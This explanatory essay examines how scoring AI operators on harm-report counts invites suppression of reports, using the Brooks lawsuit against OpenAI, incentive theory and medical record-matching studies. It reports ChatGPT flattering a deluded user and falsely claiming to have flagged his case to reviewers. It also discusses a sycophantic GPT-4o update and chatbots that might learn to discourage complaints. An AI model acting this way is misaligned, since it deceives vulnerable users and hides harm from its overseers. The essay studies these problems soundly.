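# Keeping user harm reports honest when AI operators are scored on them

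## How harm reports travel, and how their number becomes a score

A harm report is a statement by a user, a bystander or a member of staff that an AI product caused harm or nearly did. The operator is the company that runs the product, or the team inside it that receives the reports. Hospitals, airlines and factories have collected similar reports for decades. The number of reports is an obvious measure of safety, since it costs little to collect and comes from the people who were hurt. But once an operator is scored on that number, it can improve its score either by preventing harm or by receiving, accepting or counting fewer reports. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which happened.

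### One report, step by step

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks against OpenAI, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in May 2025. The complaint alleges that Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, spent some 300 hours with the chatbot over three weeks and came to believe they had found a new mathematics able to break the encryption behind global payments. It also alleges that he forgot to eat, neglected his work and wrote to security agencies to warn them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately read the whole conversation. His findings, described by Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, support the complaint's account of what happened when Brooks tried to report.

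The chain begins when harm occurs. An operator that prevents the harm, say by changing the model so that the delusion never takes hold, lowers its count honestly. At every later step the harm has already happened, so the count can fall only if reports disappear.

Next, somebody has to notice the harm. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to the complaint, and each time it reassured him. He stopped believing in his discoveries only after he described them to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of their being true near zero. A chatbot can therefore delay a report about itself without anyone intending it. The harm itself can also delay a report. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group and found loss of insight (roughly, not recognising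 that one is unwell) in 40.5% of them. The rate was 38 percentage points higher in accounts by relatives, partners and friends than in first-hand ones. Either people who have lost insight cannot report on themselves, or relatives write in about the worst cases, and the data do not separate these explanations.

The person must then attribute the harm to the product, and a report can be lost at this step without anyone doing anything wrong. Brooks was left worrying that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, and someone who settles on that explanation may see a doctor and never write to the company.

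Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. It answered that it would escalate the conversation, and later that "multiple critical flags have been submitted" and that human reviewers would look at it. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. A less stubborn user would have left believing that he had filed a report, and this could have happened without anyone at OpenAI deciding anything. According to an OpenAI help page, users can report harm by clicking the thumbs-down icon under a message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Many people would not look there. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found no feedback mechanism in 8. When they tested their own prototype on 13 eBay users, some of those who had a serious harm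 to report skipped the thumbs icons and searched the menus, because they thought the icons were just for voting. Designers choose where the button goes, but their motive may only be to keep the screen tidy.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support address to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", and offered full transcripts. The operator then had to accept the message as a report, and the complaint alleges that it took several emails to get past automated replies to a person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried OpenAI's web form for European users in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers, posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, reported 20 harmful answers separately and received one reply in two weeks. The other 19 may still have been read, because a company can log a report without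 answering it, but senders who hear nothing learn that reporting is pointless. It is hard to tell at this step whether an operator is turning reports away deliberately. Among the users of companion chatbots whose accounts appear in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one could not post a report because of technical failures. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested, and may well have believed, that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the bot (trick it past its safeguards).

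An accepted report needs a category. The support agent who finally answered Brooks conceded that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors". But Adler found that the replies as a whole were largely generic or misdirected, with advice on personalization settings. If a clerk files such a message as a question about settings, it won't be counted as psychological harm. Recording a harm under a category that is not counted is called reclassification. It can be fraud, but often it happens because of the categories on offer. ChatGPT's users make the first classification when they pick an issue, and Frik and colleagues found that the preset lists in such products always covered output quality, such as accuracy or tone, and only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. The web form at OpenAI's *Report Content* is for reports of "potential policy violations or illegal content",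 and it is not obvious that a chatbot's flattery is either. A manager could lower the count by narrowing a definition, without changing any individual report.

Someone then has to pass the report on to people who can act. Adler says support never escalated the case to Trust & Safety, the team ChatGPT had mentioned to Brooks. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress, but this did not address the complaint about the support desk. A hand-off can fail because a manager blocks it, or because the desk has too few people and too little training. Among other things, Adler advised companies to staff their support teams properly.

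The last step is counting. Brooks's case did enter a public tally, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles from news coverage. The OECD's entry, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), is based on a press article, and Brooks's emails to the company played no part in it.

### Channels outside the operator's control

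The operator runs the thumbs-down button and the support address, and usually also staff escalation, in which an employee who sees a harmful conversation raises it with a superior or a safety team. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between having the operator collect reports and having an outside body do it. The operator knows most about the system and can repair it, but it can also narrow what it asks about or ignore the answers. An outside body has little information beyond the reports and cannot change the product, though it can bring in the press or the courts.

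Public incident databases are one such outside channel. The largest include the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers and editors submit press reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases built on media coverage, like this one, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, "counts track who publishes", so a company with a mature programme for disclosing its own faults appears to have more failures than one without. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) still treats such totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, arguing that under-reporting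 outweighs double counting. That seems fair for a total, but a lower bound is much less help in ranking one company against another.

Regulators are the other outside channel. Some hear from companies under incident-reporting laws, and some from the public. The US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, has received complaints about ChatGPT. Gizmodo described one from a parent in Utah whose son was having a delusional breakdown while the chatbot advised him not to take his medication. FedScoop (2025) published a batch of complaints, including one from a bereaved parent about an obscene remark ChatGPT made during a conversation after a son's funeral. That complaint begins, "This may not be the right place for this". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting under official guidelines, and citizen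 reporting by the public and journalists. It argues for using all three because each has gaps on its own.

### The count identity

The capture rate is the share of harms that actually occurred which end up in the count. With it, the whole problem fits on one line:

**reported count = harms that occurred × capture rate**

Suppression is anything that lowers the capture rate, deliberately or not, such as a hidden report button or fear of blame. The chain above shows why the rate can be low even if nobody intends it. After the harm itself there are seven steps (noticing, attributing, filing, accepting, classifying, passing on, counting), and the capture rate is the product of the shares of cases that get through each one. If 80% of the cases that reach each step get through it, the capture rate is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. Lowering the share at any one step from 80% to 40% halves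 the final count.

Take a product that causes 1,000 harms in a year, with a capture rate of 20%.

| What changes | Harms | Capture rate | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Harm halves | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Capture halves | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Harm falls by a fifth, capture doubles | 800 | 40% | 320 |

The two teams that report 100 look the same, although one prevented 500 harms and the other prevented none. The team in the last row prevented 200 harms and made reporting easier, but its count makes it look 60% worse than before. Because it doubled its capture rate, it would have had to halve the harm to keep its count at 200.

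Usually nobody knows either factor. The Brooks complaint cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs consistent with mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking. The support group whose data Morrin and colleagues used received 237 responses in six months, covering all chatbots. Dividing the second number by the first would not give a capture rate, because signs of illness in a user don't establish that the product caused harm, and the group was not a channel for complaints to OpenAI.

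The identity also requires a count without duplicates or mistaken reports, but real counts include entries that don't belong. The complaints that FedScoop published, for example, include billing disputes and the story of a victim who lost thousands in a hotel-review scam run through a website with "openai" in its address. Someone has to remove such entries, and whoever has that power can also abuse it. A fair comparison also requires counting reports per user or per hour of use, because an unchanged product with twice as many users will cause roughly twice the harm.

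### When the count becomes a score

A scored count is a number of reports that something depends on. Inside a company, it may be a team's quarterly target or part of a manager's bonus, or head office may use it to rank products. A hospital that buys a chatbot can set a maximum number of reported harms in the contract, and a consumer group can turn the count into a public safety rating. The law can set a threshold above which a regulator investigates or restricts a product. Dai and colleagues describe a similar system already used for vaccines, in which US health agencies monitor the reports in their vaccine database and investigate when a particular side effect appears abnormally often.

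Insurance may bring another version of this to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an index of AI incidents from press-based counts and company disclosures, including the number of accounts Anthropic bans, and compares it with usage. The paper acknowledges that press counts rise with public attention to AI, and that company figures rise when a company spends more on detection. An insurer that priced on the raw index would therefore charge a company more for being careful.

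There is already a small example of what optimising on user feedback can do. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users to a dangerous degree. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI said one contributing factor was an extra training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users were rating answers, not reporting harm, so the parallel is loose, but they also start a harm report in ChatGPT by clicking the thumbs-down icon.

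Users then complained on Twitter that the model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. This is an example of learning use, in which an organisation uses reports to find and fix causes. Accountability use means judging or penalising someone based on reports. The same facts can serve both purposes. Brooks first offered OpenAI his transcripts because, he wrote, "I fear others may not be as lucky", and later sued for damages. His complaint now quotes the support agent's frank reply, that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards", as an admission by the company. A company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably want support agents to be less frank in future.

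Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Companies will not voluntarily report their own failures to a regulator if doing so brings a fine. The paper suggests that serving both purposes may require separate systems, one for learning and one that can lead to audits. Some workplaces try to combine the two through a just culture, a rule that staff may report honest errors without punishment but can still be punished for reckless or wilful acts.

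The score also depends on which events go into the count. Wei and Heim distinguish harm events, which did real damage, from near misses, which could have done so but did not. A chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking her medication has produced a near miss if she ignores it. Near misses are valuable for learning because they carry much of the same information about causes without anyone being hurt. They are also the easiest reports to lose, because no injured person keeps following up. The boundary between the two categories depends on how the operator defines harm. An operator whose definition began at hospital admission could record three weeks of delusion at home as a near miss. If its score covered only harm events, the count would fall without anyone having deleted a report.

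## What incentive theory predicts when reports are counted against a team

When a team redefines harm until its count falls, the count no longer reflects what happens to users. Social scientists described this problem half a century ago, and economists have since worked out when to expect it and how bad it should get.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a regularity seen in past data tends to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The familiar slogan that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target is a later paraphrase. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may have been real but depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose a company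 notices, before it has any targets, that its more harmful products draw more reports. Nobody gained by losing a report then, so the pattern may not survive once bonuses depend on the number of reports.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure people will feel to falsify it, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was supposed to track. With harm reports, the damage to the reporting process may matter more than the misleading number, because support agents who have learned to keep complaints vague will go on doing so after the company drops the target. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of crime figures in Washington, quotes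 a 1969 passage in which Campbell had already named the likely method, "politically motivated changes in record keeping".

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four variants, some of which can occur without cheating. In the regressional variant, selecting the best score also selects for luck. If forty teams are equally safe, the one with the fewest reports was probably lucky. The extremal variant appears when a score leaves its usual range, as when a team has no reports because the reporting form is broken. In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims, and it is the one that fits a team scored on its report count.

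A scored count fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the formal version, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's goals, and the agent then finds another cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. For harm reports, that other cause is the capture rate. A head office that reads a falling count as falling harm assumes the capture rate is constant, even though scoring the count gives teams a reason to lower it.

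Harm reports can become unreliable even if no manager sets out to suppress them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI models can adapt to an evaluation without anyone instructing them to, and that monitoring after release can lose its value just as tests before release do. A chatbot trained to attract fewer harm reports could learn to give safer answers, but it could also learn to talk upset users out of complaining.

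### Effort goes to the measured task

A number can do damage even when nobody falsifies it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker's attention is limited, so an hour on one task makes the next hour on any other task more costly. Higher pay for the measured task then draws effort away from the rest. Their running example is teachers' pay. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that they would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. (One teacher in South Carolina found a shorter route in 1989 and passed pupils the answers.)

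In their clearest result, a customer wants a home builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work with care and courtesy, which are harder to check. A job done without any care is worth nothing to the customer. The builder is willing to do some work without extra pay, so a flat fee still buys some effort, which the builder will divide as the customer likes. If the customer adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra, so the builder stops taking care and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for finishing on time fails too, because the builder then ignores the schedule. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even for a builder who is indifferent to financial risk.

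A support desk at an AI company is much like the builder. Head office can count the harm reports the desk accepts, but it can't easily measure whether an agent patiently drew the story out of a confused user or noticed that six complaints had the same cause. If that work is essential and most agents would do some of it anyway, the desk should have no target for the number of reports.

The result weakens if doing one task makes the other easier. In the teaching example, the best reward for test scores rises when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones. Likewise, engineers who read reports closely may find harm easier to prevent, and a reward for prevention would then encourage reading. But scoring a team on its number of reports rewards it for losing reports as well as for preventing harm.

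Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be worthwhile to divide tasks between employees according to how easily the tasks can be measured. The employee with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weak incentives, and the one with the easily measured tasks gets strong incentives. An operator could thus give a target to the engineers who repair the model but not to the people who receive reports. They warn that some tasks can't be separated, which is a serious limit here because the division fails if the engineers with the target also design the report button.

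Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employ their own sales staff while others use independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a company employed its own staff was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. This supports the general idea that poor measurement goes with weaker incentives, but it is not evidence about whether sales staff hid anything.

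### A small model of prevention and suppression

The following model is only an illustration and comes from no published paper. An operator starts with one unit of harm and one unit of reports. It can prevent a share *a* of the harm, and it can suppress a share *s* of the reports that the remaining harm would produce. Since the count is harm multiplied by the capture rate, the count that reaches the score is (1 − a)(1 − s). The operator loses B for each unit of that count, so B is the weight of the score. It also pays for both efforts, and each gets steadily more expensive as it does more. It chooses a and s to minimise

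B(1 − a)(1 − s) + kₐ·a²/2 + kₛ·s²/2

Here kₐ stands for how costly prevention is and kₛ for how costly suppression is, counting the labour, the risk of exposure and any bad conscience. At the minimum, a little more of either effort costs exactly what it saves. Differentiating with respect to a, and then s, gives the two first-order conditions:

kₐ·a = B(1 − s)

kₛ·s = B(1 − a)

If B is smaller than both kₐ and kₛ, the solution is a = B(kₛ − B)/(kₐkₛ − B²) and s = B(kₐ − B)/(kₐkₛ − B²). In the table, B is 1, kₐ is 4, and only the suppression parameter, kₛ, varies.

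| Cost of suppression | Prevention (a) | Suppression (s) | Change in harm | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | 0.25 | 0 | −25% | −25% |
| Same as prevention (kₛ = 4) | 0.20 | 0.20 | −20% | −36% |
| Cheap (kₛ = 1.25) | 0.06 | 0.75 | −6% | −77% |

Where suppression is cheap, the operator does less than a third as much prevention as in the middle row, although prevention costs the same in both. This is because the operator's gain from preventing a little more harm, B(1 − s) on the right-hand side of the first condition, shrinks as it suppresses more reports. With no suppression, each harm it prevents takes a full report off the count, but when three quarters of the reports are suppressed, the same engineering work takes off only a quarter of a report. Suppression therefore not only hides harm but also lowers the return on prevention, so the operator prevents less.

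The score can also rank operators in the wrong order. Suppose two operators each start with 100 harms and 100 reports. Suppressing reports takes the first as much effort as preventing harms, but takes the second little effort. The first ends the year with 80 harms and 64 reports, and the second with 94 harms and 23 reports, so the second gets the better score despite having more harms.

A disappointed head office might raise the stakes, B. When reports are easy to suppress, this soon backfires. The operator prevents about 8% of the harm at B = 0.5, and prevention peaks at 8.5% when B is roughly 0.68. It then falls, and at B = 1.25 the operator prevents nothing and suppresses every report, so head office would see a perfect score. When suppression is harder (kₛ = 4), doubling B from 1 to 2 raises prevention from 20% to 33%, although suppression rises by the same amount.

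The analysis so far assumes that the operator cares only about its score, which is too harsh on most companies. Suppose that harm also hurts the operator directly, through lost customers or concern for them, and call that loss V. The first condition becomes kₐ·a = V + B(1 − s). With V = 1 and no score, the operator prevents 25% of the harm. Adding a score of B = 1 raises that to 37.5% even when suppression is easy, but the operator then hides half of the remaining reports. A regulator might reasonably accept that trade-off on these numbers.

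But the calculation leaves out what the operator learns from reports. Without them, it may no longer know what to fix, which raises the cost of prevention, kₐ. If kₐ rises by more than 40% and managers overlook this connection when they set their targets, the scored operator would prevent less harm than one with no score. Whether scoring helps can therefore depend on how much of an operator's safety work relies on reading complaints. Work on harms that crash logs don't record, such as a slowly growing delusion, probably relies on complaints heavily.

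### Too many reports

Some rules instead punish the failure to report. Banks have long had to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In the United States, they risk a fine for missing a case of money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effects of this imbalance.

A bank is never certain whether a payment is illicit, so it compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it might face for not filing. Suppose a report costs $50 in staff time, one in a hundred payments of a certain kind is illicit, and investigators find a fifth of the illicit ones without a report. The expected fine for staying silent is then 0.2% of the full fine. If the full fine is $10,000, the expected fine is $20, and the bank doesn't report the payment. If the full fine is $100,000, the expected fine is $200, and the bank reports the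 payment even though it is almost certainly innocent. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every payment, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

In Takáts's model, as fines rise, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to their level without fines. At that point society is worse off than without fines because it also pays for the paperwork. Fines between these extremes can help only if filing a report costs enough relative to checking a payment. By the paper's formula, if 10% of payments involve laundering and the bank's checks are right nine times in ten, some level of fine works as long as checking costs no more than about seven times as much as filing. If the checks are right only six times in ten, checking must cost less than half as much as filing. Automatic forms that make filing almost free can therefore make over-reporting worse.

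Takáts found American figures that fit his theory. Reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose steeply, yet prosecutions peaked in 1999. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". However, these are national totals, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. The evidence from Italy is better and more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks after inspections with the trend at other banks. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, because Takáts also expects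 moderate pressure to help. An inspector can also examine both the worthless reports a bank sent and the good ones it held back, whereas a fine for failing to report addresses only the second problem.

An AI company could face both pressures at once. A target for user complaints would give its support desk a reason to accept few of them. A law that fined the company only for incidents it failed to disclose would give its lawyers a reason to send the regulator everything else they could find. Takáts's remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report, which the state could refund to the industry so that banks lose nothing on average. Such a fee might suit companies that file thousands of reports, but charging injured users would only lower the capture rate.

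### Owning up

The operator often knows about a harm before anyone else does and must decide whether to disclose it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked when people who have caused harm will report it. Someone who reports is certain to pay a penalty, while someone who stays silent pays a larger one only if the harm is detected. A person who weighs only the expected cost will report if the penalty for reporting is no more than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 20% chance of detection and a $100,000 penalty for silence, that person will report as long as the penalty for reporting is at most $20,000.

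Leniency of this kind need not encourage harm, at least where the authority can estimate the chance of detection. If the certain penalty is exactly $20,000, causing harm has the same expected cost as before, so the penalty deters as many people. The authority also saves money because it no longer has to inspect those who report themselves.

A plain scored count gives teams a strong reason to hide harms. Under such a count, a team loses one point for every known harm, whether the team disclosed it or an auditor found it later. If auditors find one hidden harm in five, a team loses an average of 0.2 points for each harm it hides and a full point for each one it discloses, so a team that cares only about its score will not disclose. To make disclosure worthwhile, the penalty for a hidden harm that auditors find would have to be at least five points. If auditors find only one in a hundred, the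 penalty would have to be at least a hundred points, and few teams have that much bonus to lose. At that detection rate, more auditing is more practical than a larger penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell think that their conclusions also apply to private employers, such as a firm that treats staff who admit to pilfering more gently than those it catches. They suggest several reasons why people often stay silent. The discount for confessing may be too small, which they think is common, or people may underestimate the risk of discovery or know that their own risk is low. Some people also don't know that they have caused any harm. An AI operator that never hears from a deluded user is in this last position, so a discount won't make it report.

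### Retaliation

The user or employee who speaks up has different worries from the operator. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who sees what the agent does and can send a message. The principal cannot verify the message, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

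If head office inspects a team only when an employee complains, the team's manager can threaten to punish the employee if inspectors ever turn up. The employee keeps quiet, no inspectors come, and the manager never has to carry out the threat, and so loses nothing by making it. By acting on every complaint and on nothing else, head office helps the manager silence its own source. If it also inspects some teams that nobody has complained about, the manager must sometimes either punish an employee who kept quiet or back down. Threats become riskier for the manager, and keeping quiet no longer guarantees that the employee is safe. Hard garbling, a survey method that records a random share of "no" answers as "yes", gives individual respondents similar cover.

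Scoring managers on the number of complaints gives them more reason to retaliate, since each complaint now counts against them even if no inspection follows. A low count may then mean only that threats are keeping people from complaining.

Very heavy penalties may also destroy the value of reports. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who has several potential victims and faces a punishment that is large compared with the gain from abuse. The offender avoids harming many people, because several accusers together are convincing. A victim therefore has reason to think that the others were spared and will stay silent, and so hesitates to accuse alone. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence while abuse stays frequent, and one remedy is a smaller punishment. Their follow-up, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*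 (2020), reaches a similar result when a court adds up accusations to decide whether the accused did anything at all. A scored count also adds up reports, but a chatbot's operator doesn't pick its victims one by one, so the argument fits a bullying manager much better than a faulty product.

### When a score should do no damage

All of these models assume that people know their options and weigh them dispassionately. In practice, suppression is often accidental, and some people report even when it hurts them because they think it is right. The figures in the small model depend on arbitrary costs, and a different cost curve would change all of them. The central point depends less on those choices. As long as the count is harm times the capture rate, each lost report reduces what a team gains by preventing harm.

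So scoring should be fairly safe where harm is hard to hide. In the model's first row, suppression is impossible, and harm and the report count both fall by 25%. Deaths come closer to this case than bad advice does, because other people record a death whether or not the operator wants them to. A reporting channel that the operator doesn't run helps for the same reason, as long as the operator can't talk users out of using it. The harm must also be traceable to the product, because a death certificate that doesn't mention a chatbot adds nothing to the operator's count.

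Modest stakes also help. For an operator that can suppress reports easily (kₛ = 1.25), lowering B from 1 to 0.25 reduces the harm it prevents only from 6% to 5%, but cuts the share of reports it suppresses from 75% to 19%. A regulator that wants information as well as safety should therefore prefer the lower stakes.

A regulator cannot tell from the count alone how many reports an operator has hidden, so it needs a second record of the same harms.

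## Checking reports against independent records of harm

In health care, a second record of an injury often exists because someone treats the patient and sends a bill. A record-matching study uses that record to measure the capture rate. Researchers find harms in a source that the scored party doesn't control, then check whether that party reported each one. If they started with the reports, they would miss the unreported harms.

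The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has run several such studies of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Its inspectors looked for harm in hospitals by reading patients' medical charts. To find falls among nursing home residents and people who receive nursing care at home, they used the bills that hospitals sent after treating the injuries.

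### What hospitals miss when little depends on the count

For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), reviewers read the charts of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. They counted any bad outcome caused by medical care, or by a failure to provide it, rather than by the patient's disease. The count included harm of any severity, preventable or not (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

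The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each event, and published the answers in July 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave answers in 2023 on 266 of the events. The hospitals had missed 49% of these events, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been recorded. The hospitals had recorded the other 94 (35%), so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. They were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

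The Becker's Hospital Review article *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the reasons hospitals gave for missing these events. Staff regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects, not harm. They found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's disease. For 16%, recording was not standard practice, and several hospitals required it only after a serious injury or a death. Hospitals conceded that they should have caught 8%, and 4% became apparent after the patient had gone home.

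Definitions alone could explain much of the gap. The inspectors judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm, so a hospital that records only mistakes would skip more than half of the events by following its own rules. Staff would be unlikely to admit in a survey that they had hidden an event, but they had little to gain from hiding most of these. Of the 94 events that the hospitals recorded, 79 were not covered by any of the federal and state reporting rules that the inspectors checked. Patients can still sue, so something was at stake, but these figures are probably close to what a reporting system captures when no high-stakes score depends on it.

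Patients could not have supplied many of the missing reports either. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that hospitals told patients about only about a third of the events.

Much of the large apparent improvement in hospitals' detection of harm since 2012 may come from counting more detection methods. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals missed 86% of harm to patients discharged in October 2008. That figure covers only incident reporting systems, in which staff write down what went wrong, and these held 40 of 293 events. The 2025 figure also counts events that hospitals found through chart review or automatic alerts. Fierce Healthcare reports that chart review flagged 54% of the recorded events and monitoring systems 40%.

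Two other differences between the studies matter less. The earlier study sorted every event into recorded or missed, while the later one left some unclear. If all the unclear events were missed, the later study's share of missed events would rise from 49% to 65%. The later study also asked hospitals about events more than four years old, compared with about two years in the earlier one, so more of the paperwork may have disappeared. Hospitals probably record more harm than they did in 2008, but that doesn't mean their staff report more of it.

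The 2012 study also shows that reporting depends heavily on what staff have learned to report. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are a common focus of hospital safety work. They had reported only 1 of 17 events linked to catheters, and only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system. The inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 of them, who said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of the 34 kept a list of events that staff had to report.

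HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examines whether hospitals reported the 94 recorded events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported 5. They reported four of the nine infections that federal rules covered, although Medicare can cut a hospital's payments for failing to report them. They reported one of the eight events that state rules covered (two events fell under both sets of rules). Two of the events they did not report to the states had contributed to a patient's death.

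Here too, many of the failures seem to result from confusion. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it developed more than three days after admission. Some hospitals could not establish whether they had reported an event, and the inspectors counted those answers as failures. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, but they suggest that a legal duty to report achieves little if the people applying it don't understand the criteria.

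### Serious falls in nursing homes

Nursing homes have more to gain from a low count. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury on Care Compare, a website for people choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also counts toward an overall rating of one to five stars. CMS calculates these fall rates from a form that the home's own staff fill in.

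HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checked nursing homes' fall reports against hospital bills from July 2022 to June 2023. The inspectors picked out hospital admissions whose diagnosis codes showed both a fall and a major injury, such as a broken bone, then looked for a nursing home that had discharged the same person within a day of the admission. A home must complete a discharge form whenever a resident goes into hospital, and the form asks how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment. If the home had entered none, the inspectors counted the fall as unreported.

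They found that the homes had not reported 18,369 of the 42,236 such falls, or 43%. These should be among the easiest harms to capture, since the resident was hurt badly enough to be hospitalized and the home had to fill in a form about it within two weeks. Staff may not have known at first that a bone was broken, but CMS expects them to correct the form once they find out.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates failed to report the largest share of their falls. Those with published rates of 2% or less had not reported almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspectors found, while those with rates of 5% or more had not reported about a third. One large non-profit home in New York reported 3 of the 13 falls found there. It had a five-star rating and a published fall rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

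Two years earlier, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) had applied the same method to companies that send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. These agencies had failed to report 55% of 39,900 serious falls. The third of agencies with the lowest published fall rates left out 78%, and the third with the highest left out 43%. Agencies also left out about 65% of falls by Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, compared with 54% of falls by white patients. An agency could therefore look safer than a rival just because it served different people, and a chatbot could look safer because its users are less likely to complain.

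### Do the ratings explain the gap?

HHS OIG notes that providers may have a "disincentive" to report falls that lower their scores. This explanation is plausible and is what the theory predicts. But neither falls study examined why providers left falls out, and the figures support the explanation less well than they first appear to.

The link between low published rates and poor reporting is partly arithmetic, since ranking homes by published rate also ranks them, to some extent, by capture rate. Chance strengthens the link. The average home in the study had just over three of these falls. If 100 homes each had exactly three, and every fall had a 57% chance of being recorded on the form whatever the home's rating, about 8 homes would record none of their falls and about 19 would record all three. Those 8 homes would have the best scores and the worst reporting, although all 100 behaved the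 same way.

HHS OIG also slightly overstates its case in suggesting that low published rates come from poor reporting and not from fewer falls. If one home publishes a rate of 1.5% and records a third of its falls, and another publishes 6% and records two-thirds, their true rates are 4.5% and 9%. The second home's true rate is twice the first's, though its published rate is four times as high. This correction is rough because the published rates include falls that the inspectors did not check, and the inspectors said they could not work out what the true rates would have been.

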